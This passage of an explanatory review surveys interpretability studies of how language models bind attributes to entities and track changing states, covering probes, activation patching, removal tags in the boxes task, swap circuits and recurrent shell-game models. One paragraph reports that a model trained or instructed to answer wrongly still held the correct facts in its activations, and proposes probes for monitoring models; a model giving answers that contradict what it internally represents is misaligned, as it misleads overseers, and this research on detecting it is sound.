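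Questions about a single character gave a different result. Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether anyone was tall in a list where nobody was. Copying in Alice's sentence from a list where she was tall moved the answer towards yes. Copying in Bob's sentence from that list, which carried a prior-entity record of a tall Alice, had almost no effect. Similarly, when the model had to name the tall character, changing the traits at the characters' own sentences changed the answer, but changing them at the sentences that followed did not.

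A second copy of the information elsewhere probably doesn't explain the null result on whether anyone is tall, because a single record of a tall person anywhere should have made the model more likely to answer yes. A probe could read the information from the activations, but the model didn't use it to answer this kind of question.

### Two bindings on one word

The model can usually do without the prior-entity slot for such questions, because it can look up the character's own words. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore looked for sentences where that doesn't work:

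"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

The model then had to complete a phrase such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the answer is "drinks". The object of "Alice prepares" doesn't appear until "food", where the model has to connect it with two people and two actions. It has to record that Alice goes with "prepares" and Bob with "consumes". Storing the four words without these pairings wouldn't help, because all four also go with "drinks".

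Each pair of sentences came with four questions, one for each combination of person and action, and guessing between the two objects gives 50%. A score of 75% isn't success either. Suppose a model stores only one binding at each object, such as "Alice prepares" at "food" and "Bob prepares" at "drinks". It gets those two questions right and guesses on the other two, so its expected score is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=75\%.$$

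Only a score well above that is evidence that a model has kept both bindings for the same object.

Qwen3-32B was barely above chance on sentences whose word order puts two bindings on one word. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both recent frontier models at the time, succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where they can attach one binding to each name. The difficulty therefore comes from the word order, not the number of facts.

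Bogdan and Lindsey offer three possible explanations for how the better models do it, but they couldn't examine the activations because the models are closed. The models might combine each person and action into a single vector, such as one for "Alice prepares". This would be a small joint representation, which needs a direction for every combination. They might keep two slots at the word "food", with Alice and "prepares" in one and Bob and "consumes" in the other. Or they might store one binding at "food" and the other at the period after it, so that neither position has to hold both.

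The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. A model that can write before it answers could split the sentence into "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food", which would give each binding its own words.

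## Can every entity's current state be read from the activations?

If a language model keeps a running record of a story, a probe should be able to read John's location from the model's activations even after a sentence that concerns only Mary. The binding experiments don't show whether this is possible, because the facts in them never change. Researchers have claimed since 2021 that probes can recover changing states, and the best accuracies now exceed 98%. It is harder to tell how much of that accuracy comes from the language model, because many states are easy to guess and a powerful probe can do the tracking itself.

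### Beakers of colored liquid

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early case that a language model's activations record the states of entities. They studied BART and T5, two transformers in which an encoder reads the whole text before a decoder writes the continuation. Unlike in a causal transformer, each word in the encoder can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, so the vector at an entity's first mention can reflect what happens to that entity later.

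Each text in the Alchemy dataset lists the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 1 green") and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Li and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors over the words that describe a beaker's starting contents, and trained a linear probe to predict its current contents from the average. The probe was right for 75.5% of the beakers with T5 and 75.0% with BART. Always predicting the starting contents would score 62.7%, and the best probe on an untrained network scored 64.9%. With T5, the probe was right about all seven beakers 14.3% of the time.

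The probe worked best on the words about the beaker in question, especially the color word. On words about other beakers, it did little better than always guessing the most common contents. The model seems to store each beaker's state at separate token positions and update the old entry in place, and a causal transformer can't make such in-place updates. Token position mattered much less in a second dataset, made from text adventure games, where reading an entity's state from mentions of a different entity lowered T5's accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%.

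Li and colleagues also intervened on the encoder's vectors. They took two texts that started with the same beaker contents but ended by draining different beakers. They then copied the vectors for the second text's drained beaker into the first text's encoding, which should then represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was compatible with both being empty 75.4% of the time, up from 37.9% before the change.

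### Most of the beakers were easy

Kim and Schuster reanalyzed the Alchemy results before designing their boxes task. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so most beakers still had their starting contents when the probe read them. Many others were empty, and an instruction to drain a beaker reveals its final state, whatever it contained before.

| Beaker's current state | Share of cases | Probe accuracy |
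|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start, or empty | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| Changed to something else | 12.4% | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues' own error analysis also fits Kim and Schuster's objection. With BART, the probe was wrong for 13.3% of the beakers that hadn't changed and 44.6% of those that had. It got more than half of the changed beakers right, but about two thirds of those beakers had ended up empty, so it could have done this by often predicting "empty". Every wrong prediction was either the beaker's starting contents or "empty".

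The other experiments had similar problems. In the adventure games, some facts were the same in every game, such as which room a chest of drawers was in. Giving the most common answer from the training data, without reading the text, scored 88.5%, not far below the 96.9% of Li and colleagues' main probe on T5. The intervention always copied activations for a drained beaker, so it may show only that the word "drain" changes the activations at the beaker's description. A test with pouring or mixing would be needed to show that those activations encode the beaker's actual contents.

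In 2021, Li and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a BART decoder trained to write out the final state. The decoder got all seven beakers right in 53.5% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. They suggest that the encoder stores some of the state nonlinearly, but a decoder of that size might also be able to work out the state from a record of the instructions.

### Assembling facts from separate readings

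A probe can stay simple if it reads only part of a fact. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built facts such as "Greg is a nurse" from separate readings of the name, the occupation and the binding between them. A single probe for whole facts would need an output for every combination of name and occupation. With separate probes, the number of outputs grows with the sum of the numbers of names and occupations rather than their product, as in a factored representation.

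Their method has three steps:

- For each kind of information (names, countries, occupations and foods), a linear probe checks the vector at every word. It returns the best-matching value, or nothing if no value matches well enough.
- A similarity score compares the part of the vectors that carries the binding IDs.
- Each country, occupation or food goes to the name with the highest similarity score.

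The second step requires knowing which directions carry the IDs. To find them, Feng and colleagues took a text about two people in two countries and moved both people's IDs to the midpoint between them. They did the same with the countries' IDs, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a small change $x$ at one name and $y$ at its country, made the opposite changes at the other pair, and measured the probability of a correct answer, $F(x,y)$. The matrix of second derivatives,

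$$H=\nabla_x\nabla_y F(x,y),$$

shows which pairs of directions restore the binding together. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the bindings of two people.

In this test, the probes read the activations of Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text contained six facts about two people. The probes were trained only on template sentences, but the test also included short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. The table gives the share of texts for which the probes got all six facts right.

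| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 97% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 26% |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 4% | 55% |

The scores for stories understate the probes' accuracy, because a single missed food makes the whole text count as wrong. For the English stories, the facts the probes returned overlapped with the true facts by 0.90 on average, where 1 means identical. The binding step was essential. With 50 random directions in place of the binding directions, the overlap fell to about a third, as expected if half the attributes went to the wrong person, since the two lists would then share three of nine distinct facts.

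The last two rows of the table show that the model's answers can be wrong while its activations still contain the right facts. Feng and colleagues got a similar result after training the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. They propose using such probes to monitor models. In a test of gender bias, the probes' outputs were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect the binding as well as the answer.

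The method would need changes to handle people who move. It assigns every country it finds to someone, so if Greg moved from Peru to Italy, it would presumably return both as his home. Feng and colleagues leave state changes to future work. Even when the facts didn't change, the similarity scores didn't clearly separate the second person from the third in texts that described three people.

### Following a football through a story

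*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) tried to recover the state after every sentence of the stories by Weston and colleagues. The stories have four people, three objects and six rooms. After every sentence, a simulator supplied each person's location and each object's holder and location, including for people and objects the sentence doesn't mention. The test covered 1,200 stories, some of them hundreds of sentences long.

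A frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B read the stories, and Liu recorded the vector in layer 14 at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence. Liu then compared two ways of finding the objects. *Direct* decoding predicts each object's location from the vectors. *Compositional* decoding predicts the people's locations and the objects' holders, then combines them with a fixed rule. If $P_{p,t}$ is person $p$'s location after sentence $t$ and $H_{o,t}$ is the holder of object $o$, the object's location is

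$$O_{o,t}=\begin{cases}P_{H_{o,t},\,t} & \text{if someone holds the object},\\ O_{o,t-1} & \text{if nobody does}.\end{cases}$$

Here is how this works for a football.

| Sentence | Mary | Holder | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| Mary picked up the football. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| Mary went to the garden. | garden | Mary | garden |
| Mary put down the football. | garden | nobody | garden |
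| Mary went to the office. | office | nobody | garden |

The third and fifth sentences are nearly identical but affect the football differently. The football's location can't be updated from the words of the current sentence alone, although Mary's location and the football's holder can. Given the correct locations and holders, the rule gave the correct location of every object in the test stories.

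### Where the memory is

The decoders also differed in how they connected one sentence to the next. The simplest used a small neural network (an MLP) to read each vector separately. Others added a *conditional random field*, which scores a whole sequence of values $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for one person or object:

$$\text{score}=s(y_1)+f_1(y_1)+\sum_{t\ge 2}\big[f_t(y_t)+(A+B_t)(y_{t-1},y_t)\big].$$

The term $s$ scores the starting value, and $f_t$ scores how well each value fits the vector at sentence $t$. $A$ scores changes from one value to another and is the same for every sentence, so it can express only a general tendency for people to stay where they are. $B_t$ also scores changes, but the decoder computes it from the current vector. After "John went to the hallway", $B_t$ can give a high score to Mary staying where she was, and after "Mary went to the garden", to her moving to the garden.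 Its role is similar to that of the gates in the entity network of Henaff and colleagues.

| Decoding | Reader | Link between sentences | Objects located correctly | Stories with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | linear | none | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Direct | MLP | depends on the sentence | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Direct | transformer | depends on the sentence | 77.5% | 24.2% |
| Compositional | MLP | none | 46.2% | 0.1% |
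| Compositional | MLP | same for every sentence | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| Compositional | MLP | depends on the sentence | 98.1% | 82.8% |
| Compositional | two-way LSTM | none | 99.6% | 92.3% |

The transformer and the LSTM need less help from the links, because they read the vectors of all the sentences together.

With the MLP and sentence-dependent links, compositional decoding scored 98.1% and direct decoding 51.5%. This compares two complete systems, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of composition. The compositional system learned from labels for people's locations and holders, while the direct one learned only from object locations. The compositional system also had about twice as many parameters and a hand-written rule for carried objects. Without links between sentences, it scored only 46.2%, so composition alone didn't help.

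The scores for people's locations are more informative, because they don't involve the composition rule. The MLP got 50.9% of these locations right when it read each vector separately, and 98.7% with sentence-dependent links. With the links, it was right in 98.5% of the cases where the person's location hadn't changed since the previous sentence. For holders, the links raised accuracy from 74.6% to 99.4%.

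Both decoders received the same vectors, each from a model that had processed the whole story so far. If the vector at the end of a sentence contained everyone's current location in a readable form, the simple MLP should have found it. A probe that correctly identified only the location of the person in the current sentence, and guessed among six rooms for the other three people, would score about 38%. Getting a second person right would raise this to 58%. These figures are rough because some locations are still unknown early in a story and easy to predict, but the MLP's 50.9% is much closer to the score expected from a record of one or two people than from a record of all four.

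The direct decoder's low score of 51.5% also suggests that the vector doesn't reliably indicate whether an object has moved, at least not in a form that this MLP could learn to read. After "Mary went to the garden", the decoder's links need to move the football only if Mary is carrying it. The decoder has no separate entry for the holder, so it depends on the vector to indicate whether the football moved.

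The decoder didn't need to look ahead in order to carry values forward. Liu also ran it using only the story so far, with probabilities instead of definite values:

$$q_t(\ell)=p(H_t=\text{nobody})\,q_{t-1}(\ell)+\sum_p p(H_t=p)\,p(P_{p,t}=\ell),$$

where $q_t(\ell)$ is the probability that the object is in room $\ell$. This formula treats the holder and the people's locations as independent, so it is another factored approximation. Accuracy was still 97.3%.

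The vectors therefore reliably mark the events, and the decoder can keep track of their effects across sentences. Liu also ran a control showing that the decoder needs little from the language model. It replaced the layer-14 vectors with the *input embeddings* of the current sentence, the vectors that enter the first layer, which contain nothing about earlier sentences. The same compositional decoder scored 98.5% with these embeddings and 98.1% with the model's activations, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

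The 98.1% accuracy is therefore no evidence that Qwen tracks anyone. The decoder can itself learn which words move a person, remember where everyone is, and apply the rule for carried objects. Liu acknowledges this and attributes the accuracy jointly to the representations, the training labels and the decoder's structure. Accuracy was also similar for Qwen2.5-0.5B (98.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B (97.2%), as one would expect if the decoder does the tracking, although larger models generally track entities better when they have to answer questions.

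Running the simple MLP on the embeddings too would be useful, because the difference between that score and 50.9% would show how much the model's vector adds about people the current sentence doesn't mention. Tang and colleagues also had little success reading the whole situation from one vector in the boxes task. Their probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%, while probes for the contents of the box in question reached nearly 90%.

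### Decodable, stored and used

A successful probe shows that a property can be computed from the activations, but not that the model has already computed it. A sufficiently powerful probe could also compute where everyone is from a complete transcript of a story, because the transcript determines their locations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure what a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probes to predict it. ELMo can't have represented these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. An MLP probe predicted 97.3% of the real labels correctly and 92.8% of the random ones. A linear probe did about as well on the real labels,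 at 97.2%, but predicted only 71.2% of the random ones, so its accuracy on the real labels is better evidence about what ELMo represents.

Controls that assign random labels to words test whether a probe can memorize, but a probe that tracks a state has to learn rules. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for such probes in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program, but never in between. Probes could partly recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. A linear probe scored 63% on average, and the largest probe scored 82%.

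Jin and Rinard found evidence that their small transformer represented the robot's actual state. The alternative was that it stored only the commands and the probe computed their effects. In that case, a new probe should have learned equally well if the commands meant something else, for example if "move" turned the robot and "turn right" moved it. When they retrained their probes on labels from such altered worlds, accuracy dropped. Liu's decoder would probably adapt to altered meanings easily, since it can learn the effects of the events from word embeddings alone.

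A model may store a property without using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task, yet a probe could tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy. A probe on the same kind of network trained on ordinary sentences scored 82.9%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a related comparison, probe accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 61.4% when training started from random embeddings instead.

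Language models can also give a wrong answer when the right one can be read from their activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model chose wrongly among competing values. A linear probe on the final layer still identified the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a probe could often read a concept's broader category from Qwen3 14B's activations, but changing the activations along the same directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

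*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing that property from the activations and measuring how the model's predictions change. It found that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the property. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues generally don't count probing alone as an explanation of a model's mechanism.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these vectors, but patching them no longer changed the answer. The score of 50.9% for people's locations is also limited evidence, because it covers only one layer and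 the last position of each sentence. The model could still store John's location at the words about John, where attention can retrieve it when a question comes.

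## What happens inside a language model when one entity changes?

Liu's decoder tracked a football from room to room, but the decoder itself could have been doing the tracking. Tang and colleagues looked for a record inside the language model. They used the boxes task again to examine what pretrained models do when an object enters a box, leaves it or moves to another. Most of their results come from CodeLlama-13B, with checks on the smaller Gemma-2-2B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B. In their example, the contents of Box 1 change twice.

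| Sentence | Box 1 now contains |
|---|---|
| The peach is in Box 1. | peach |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | peach, watch |
| Remove the jar from Box 2. | peach, watch |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. | peach, watch, apple |

The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue it.

### Before the question or after it

A model could keep a record of all the boxes and update it with every sentence. Or it could wait for the question and then work out what is in Box 1, either by going through the changes layer by layer (first the peach, then the peach and the watch, then all three objects) or by gathering the three objects in parallel.

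Tang and colleagues used linear probes on the vector at the final "the" to test for a running record. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing, while probes for whether each object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%.

A score just under 30% is about what one would expect from a vector that contains nothing about the other boxes. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, a probe that gets one box right and guesses among the other six for everything else scores

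$$\tfrac17+\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac16\approx 29\%.$$

The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because most objects are not in the box. If a text mentions nine objects and the box contains one of them, a probe that always answers "no" is right 89% of the time. Tang and colleagues also report how many of the box's objects the probes found, and how many of the objects they named were really there. The figures for CodeLlama-13B are more informative:

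| Where the probes read | Share of the box's objects found | Share of named objects that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Box number in a sentence about a change | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 63% | 57% |

Probes can read the contents of Box 1 much more easily within two words of its number in the question. If the model had stored the contents at the last mention of Box 1 before the question, the probes there should have done better. The result was similar for Llama-3.1-70B, where probes at that earlier mention found 51% of the objects, and 15% of the objects they named were correct. However, the probes at the box numbers read only the last layer, and a model that stored a box's contents for use at later words would more plausibly store them in the middle layers. These scores are therefore weaker evidence against storage at separate positions than against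 a single record at the end.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether the model works through the changes layer by layer once it has read the question. They trained probes to read what the box had contained at earlier points in the story. If the model went through the changes in order, "peach and watch" should be easiest to read in an earlier layer than "peach, watch and apple". In both CodeLlama and Llama, probe accuracy for the earlier contents peaked at around the same layers as for the current contents, but the peak was lower. This is the expected result if the model gathers everything in parallel, because the old contents overlap with the new ones.

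### Putting an object in

When a sentence puts the watch into Box 1, the model adds an entry for the watch and leaves the one for the peach as it was. Tang and colleagues traced how the model finds these entries by copying the outputs of individual attention heads from a run on a text with different objects. They found a route with four stages:

1. At "Box 1" in the sentence about the watch, heads in early layers record the watch's place in the order of the text.
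2. At "Box 1" in the question, heads in the middle layers attend to the earlier "Box 1" and copy that record.
3. At the final "the", other heads fetch the record from the box number in the question.
4. Heads in later layers use it to find the word "watch" and raise its probability.

This is a lookback of the kind that Prakash and colleagues found in stories where nothing changes. The model retrieves the peach from the opening description by a similar route. In CodeLlama, many of the same heads handle both objects in the last two stages, but mostly different heads handle them in the first two. The different heads can still do equivalent work. When Tang and colleagues replaced the first-stage heads for the peach with those for the watch, and vice versa, the model kept more of its accuracy than after doing the same at any other stage. Both routes also use the same directions in the residual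 stream to pass on an object's place in the text.

CodeLlama's mistakes are easier to understand if the model stores several entries for each box rather than a single list. After a sentence that added objects to a box, the model gave the complete contents only 19% of the time. It usually named only the original objects or only the new ones. This pattern would be less likely if the model had already merged the two sets into one record.

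### Taking an object out

Removing an object is harder for a model that can't rewrite old entries. After the jar is taken out of Box 2, the vector at "jar" in the opening description still encodes its location as Box 2, so the model needs some other way to keep "jar" out of the answer.

Tang and colleagues compared the scores that CodeLlama gave to objects with and without a sentence describing the removal of one object. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects, probably because it made the model more likely to name any object. The removed object gained the least, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, but less far, when it was removed from a box that the question wasn't about. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested showed the same pattern, including two without special training on code.

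To find the source of this effect, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each object-box pair as "never there", "there" or "removed". In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2". The researchers then erased the directions the probes had found, one layer at a time. Erasing them at "jar" in the early layers made the model name the jar again, along with whatever else was in the box, but erasing them at "2" did not bring the jar back. The model therefore relies on a *removal tag* attached to the object's word.

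Word order can explain why such a tag is not specific to a box. A causal transformer computes the vector at "jar" without using the later words "from Box 2", so the tag can't include the box. Tang and colleagues put the object before the box in every sentence. Testing sentences such as "From Box 2, remove the jar" would show whether the model can attach a more specific tag when the box is named first.

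A probe on the vector at the box number can tell which object has left which box, but the model doesn't use this more specific information for removals. The information also became harder to read as the text went on, while the tag at the object's word stayed about as clear. Tang and colleagues suggest this is one reason models track entities better when they write out intermediate steps, since each step covers a shorter stretch of text.

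The model stores each event with the sentence that describes it and combines the events when it answers, rather than accumulating removal tags into a running record of what is gone. Probes did little better than chance at reading the results of all earlier sentences from the latest box number. The model stores a move as two changes, a removal tag on the object and a new entry at the destination box.

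### One removal, two boxes

A removal tag that doesn't specify a box fails the test of independence, because changing the contents of one box can change the model's answer about another. The original boxes task could not reveal this because each object appears in only one box, so suppressing a removed object everywhere gives the right answer.

Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which the model gives the wrong answer, with 300 examples of each. In the first, the hat is in Box 3, but the text says to remove it from Box 0. In the second, Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. In the third, the text removes a peach from Box 1, and the next sentence puts it into Box 0. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the removal tag at the best single layer restored it in those cases.

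| Situation | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Restored, 13B | Restored, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat "removed" from a box without one | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed, then put elsewhere | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The example with two pills is the clearest test because its instruction is unambiguous. When an instruction removes a hat from a box that has none, a reader might reasonably conclude that the writer meant the hat in Box 3. In the pill example, Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, yet removing the one in Box 0 also erased the one in Box 3 in more than half of CodeLlama's answers and more than a quarter of Llama's.

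The repairs support Tang and colleagues' explanation. If the models had left out these objects for an unrelated reason, erasing a tag on one word would not have restored most of them. The repair worked less well when an object returned, probably because the model also has to work out that the "put" came after the "remove", and erasing the tag doesn't help with that. Llama almost never failed in this situation, so it can take the order of events into account. Its 50% repair rate there is based on only a few failures.

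The larger model did better in all three situations, so the problem may shrink further in still larger models. But even Llama erased the wrong hat about half the time. The removal tag appears in most of the models tested, and how much damage it does depends on which other mechanisms compete with it.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

A sentence can swap the contents of two boxes without naming any object. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied how four instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models process such sentences. In their main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After a sentence swaps the items in R and S, the model must say what Box R contains.

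A model could respond to the swap by binding the sock to Box R and the rabbit to Box S straight away. It could also leave the original bindings in place and redirect the search when the question comes. If the three boxes have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, the redirection is

$$\rho(0)=1,\qquad \rho(1)=0,\qquad \rho(2)=2.$$

A question about Box R starts from ID 0. The swap changes this to ID 1, which leads to the sock, whose place in the opening description hasn't changed.

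Oh and Demberg found that the models redirect the search. In Gemma-2-9B, they copied vectors between texts that differed in only one respect, such as which object Box S contained. Information about the two boxes affected the answer mainly through the swap sentence and the question. Information about the sock travelled more directly, from the word "sock" in the opening description to the answer position in the later layers. If the swap had created a new record for Box R, information about the sock should have reached the answer through that record.

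They also took the vector at the full stop after the swap from a text with a different arrangement, copied it into the same position in the original text, and asked about each of the three boxes in turn. If that position held a complete updated record, the copy should have changed the answers for all the boxes involved, but it had a clear effect only on the box in the original question. Copying the vector at the colon just before the answer affected all three, but this is less informative because in late layers that vector may already contain the answer. The full-stop test also covers only one position, so it could miss a record spread over several words of the swap sentence.

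### The route of one swap

Oh and Demberg then identified the attention heads that carry out the redirection and sorted them into five groups. The table shows how each group processes the question about Box R and how many of its heads remained in Gemma-2-9B after they removed those that contributed little.

| Group | What it does | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Binding anchor | marks Box S at its place in the opening description | 0 |
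| Swap position transmitter | passes that mark along the swap sentence | 1 |
| Position updater | directs attention to the place of S instead of R | 9 |
| Dereferencer | picks up the resulting pointer at the colon before the answer | 17 |
| Answer retriever | follows the pointer to "sock" and raises its probability | 11 |

No attention heads remain in the binding anchor group in this model, perhaps because the vectors already contain the information about Box S by the time the other groups use it.

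The whole circuit has 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. When Oh and Demberg replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the model still ranked the correct object above the other candidates 89% of the time. The complete model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the rate of guessing among three objects. The circuits in the other three models had between 40 and 83 heads and scored between 71% and 91%. The lowest score was for Llama-3.2-3B, which also scored 71% with all its heads intact.

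The dereferencer heads carry a pointer to the object, not the object itself. Oh and Demberg showed this by copying only the heads' attention patterns, which are the weights the heads give to each earlier word. Copying the patterns from a text where the right answer was in the first position raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. Copying them from a text with the same arrangement but an egg in place of the sock raised the score of "egg" by only 0.26.

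### How Gemma and Llama match IDs

Oh and Demberg then tested how the dereferencer heads match a query at the colon with keys at earlier words. They shifted the binding ID in the queries, in the keys at the boxes and objects, or in both, and measured how far attention moved from the correct box and object towards another pair. In the table, a factor of 1 means no change in the balance of attention between the two pairs.

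| ID shifted in | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 14 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Keys | 8 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Neither (random direction) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as the binding-ID account predicts. Shifting either the keys or the queries redirects attention, and shifting both restores the original match, just as swapping both sets of IDs put Alice back in Paris in Feng and Steinhardt's model. Gemma-3-12B shows the same pattern, but very weakly. In the Llama models, shifting the keys has most of the effect, and shifting the queries as well doesn't restore the original match. Llama-3.2-3B gave the same result when Oh and Demberg counted only the questions it had answered correctly, so its lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

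All four models therefore seem to apply the swap when they look for the answer, but they don't all find the matching entry in the same way. The differences could also reflect the method, which assumes that each binding ID is approximately a fixed direction. If the Llama models store query IDs in a more complicated form, adding a direction would miss it.

### From one swap to many

Redirecting a search gets harder with every additional swap. Suppose the text first swaps R and S and then S and T. To find what Box T contains, the model has to undo the latest swap first. The item in T came from S, and before that from R, so the answer is the rabbit. In terms of binding IDs, the model needs

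$$\rho_1(\rho_2(2))=\rho_1(1)=0.$$

The result for each swap is the starting point for the swap before it, so with a dozen swaps, a model has to either follow a long chain after it reads the question or combine swaps beforehand. Oh and Demberg got similar results with five boxes and a distracting second swap, but they leave texts with several relevant swaps to future work.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* found that transformers trained on shuffles do combine them beforehand, using associative scans. Their late layers contained the full current state, which the boxes models apparently lack. Neither kind of model applied the changes one at a time.

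Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the boxes task explains the difference. Sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" name the object, so the model can retrieve it and has little need for a stored state. This can't be the whole explanation, because the swap sentences in Oh and Demberg's texts name no objects, and the models left the original bindings in place there too.

Differences in training probably matter as well. Training on shuffles rewarded the models for having the full order at every position, which training on ordinary text rarely does. After a sentence about Box 1, the next word seldom depends on what is in the other six boxes, so a model that can look everything up later predicts nearly as well if it waits. The two explanations are hard to separate because the trained models also had to follow a hundred shuffles, too many for a quick search at the end.

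### A model that builds its state layer by layer

A newer experiment did find a state that the model builds one change at a time. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on videos of a ball under one of several identical cups that trade places. During training, the model had to give the ball's position after every short group of frames and at the end. Qwen3.5-4B has eight ordinary attention layers, with simple recurrent layers between them.

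Linear probes could read the ball's position from this model, but only from deeper and deeper layers as the game went on. The position became readable one attention layer later for about every two swaps, and after about ten swaps the model had no layers left. This resembles the layer-by-layer process that Tang and colleagues looked for in the boxes task and didn't find. It is also what one would expect from Mozer and colleagues' criticism of transformers.

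But the limit of ten swaps may be specific to what that model learned. When Ye and colleagues trained the same architecture only on shell games, and on twice as many of them, it got at least 90% right with up to 30 swaps. Eight attention layers that each handle two swaps can't track 30, so the model presumably learned to combine swaps somehow.

They also built a version in which each attention layer can read its own earlier outputs, so the state no longer has to move up through the layers. Probes could read the ball's location after this version's fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps. It answered 99% of 50-swap games correctly after training on at most 30 swaps, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. It could also track up to three balls under five cups, with at least 87% accuracy after 50 swaps.

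So a pretrained model can learn to keep a current state when its training requires one at every step. These results don't show that it would do so when reading ordinary stories. In the shell game, the model has to keep a current state because the cups look the same and no single frame shows where the ball is.

### Events in the text, memory in the decoder

Liu's high accuracy on whole stories is compatible with the failure of Tang and colleagues' probes. At each sentence, those probes could decode that sentence's effect, but not the combined result of all the sentences so far. Liu's decoder needs only the individual events because it adds them up itself.

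A model that gathers facts when it reaches the question needs those facts to be in the text. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models to track changes to hidden variables whose starting values were not in the context, as in a magician's trick with a secret number. The models failed at this, and in games of yes-or-no questions about a hidden choice, they eventually contradicted themselves. Huang and colleagues call such models "reactive post-hoc solvers", which agrees with what the boxes experiments found inside language models.

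### How much a failed probe proves

The case against a running record relies heavily on failed probes, but a probe can fail even when the information is present. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested this with arithmetic questions in two ordinary and two looped language models. Changing one digit in a question measurably changed the vector at the last word. A probe that could compare ten versions of the same question identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the models, and more often in the fourth. An ordinary probe, given one question at a time, identified it 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even after 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52%.

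By that standard, a score of 30% doesn't prove that the other objects' locations are absent. But the boxes task is easier for a probe. Although Merin's ordinary probes failed when they had to generalize to new kinds of question, they read the digits 96% to 100% of the time on bare additions that differed only in their numbers. The boxes task is closer to those additions because Tang and colleagues' texts all follow one template.

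Interventions avoid the problem, and Merin used them to test whether models carry an intermediate result forward. In two-step problems, the model had to work out $b$ from two digits and use it to find $a$ without writing $b$ down. Merin replaced all the vectors between the equation for $b$ and the last word before the answer with those from another problem. The answer changed to fit the other value of $b$ in at most 0.3% of cases, whereas replacing the vector at one of the original digits changed the answer accordingly in 88% to 90%. The model did not carry $b$ forward as it processed the text, although a weaker effect in another comparison leaves open whether it began preparing the answer early.

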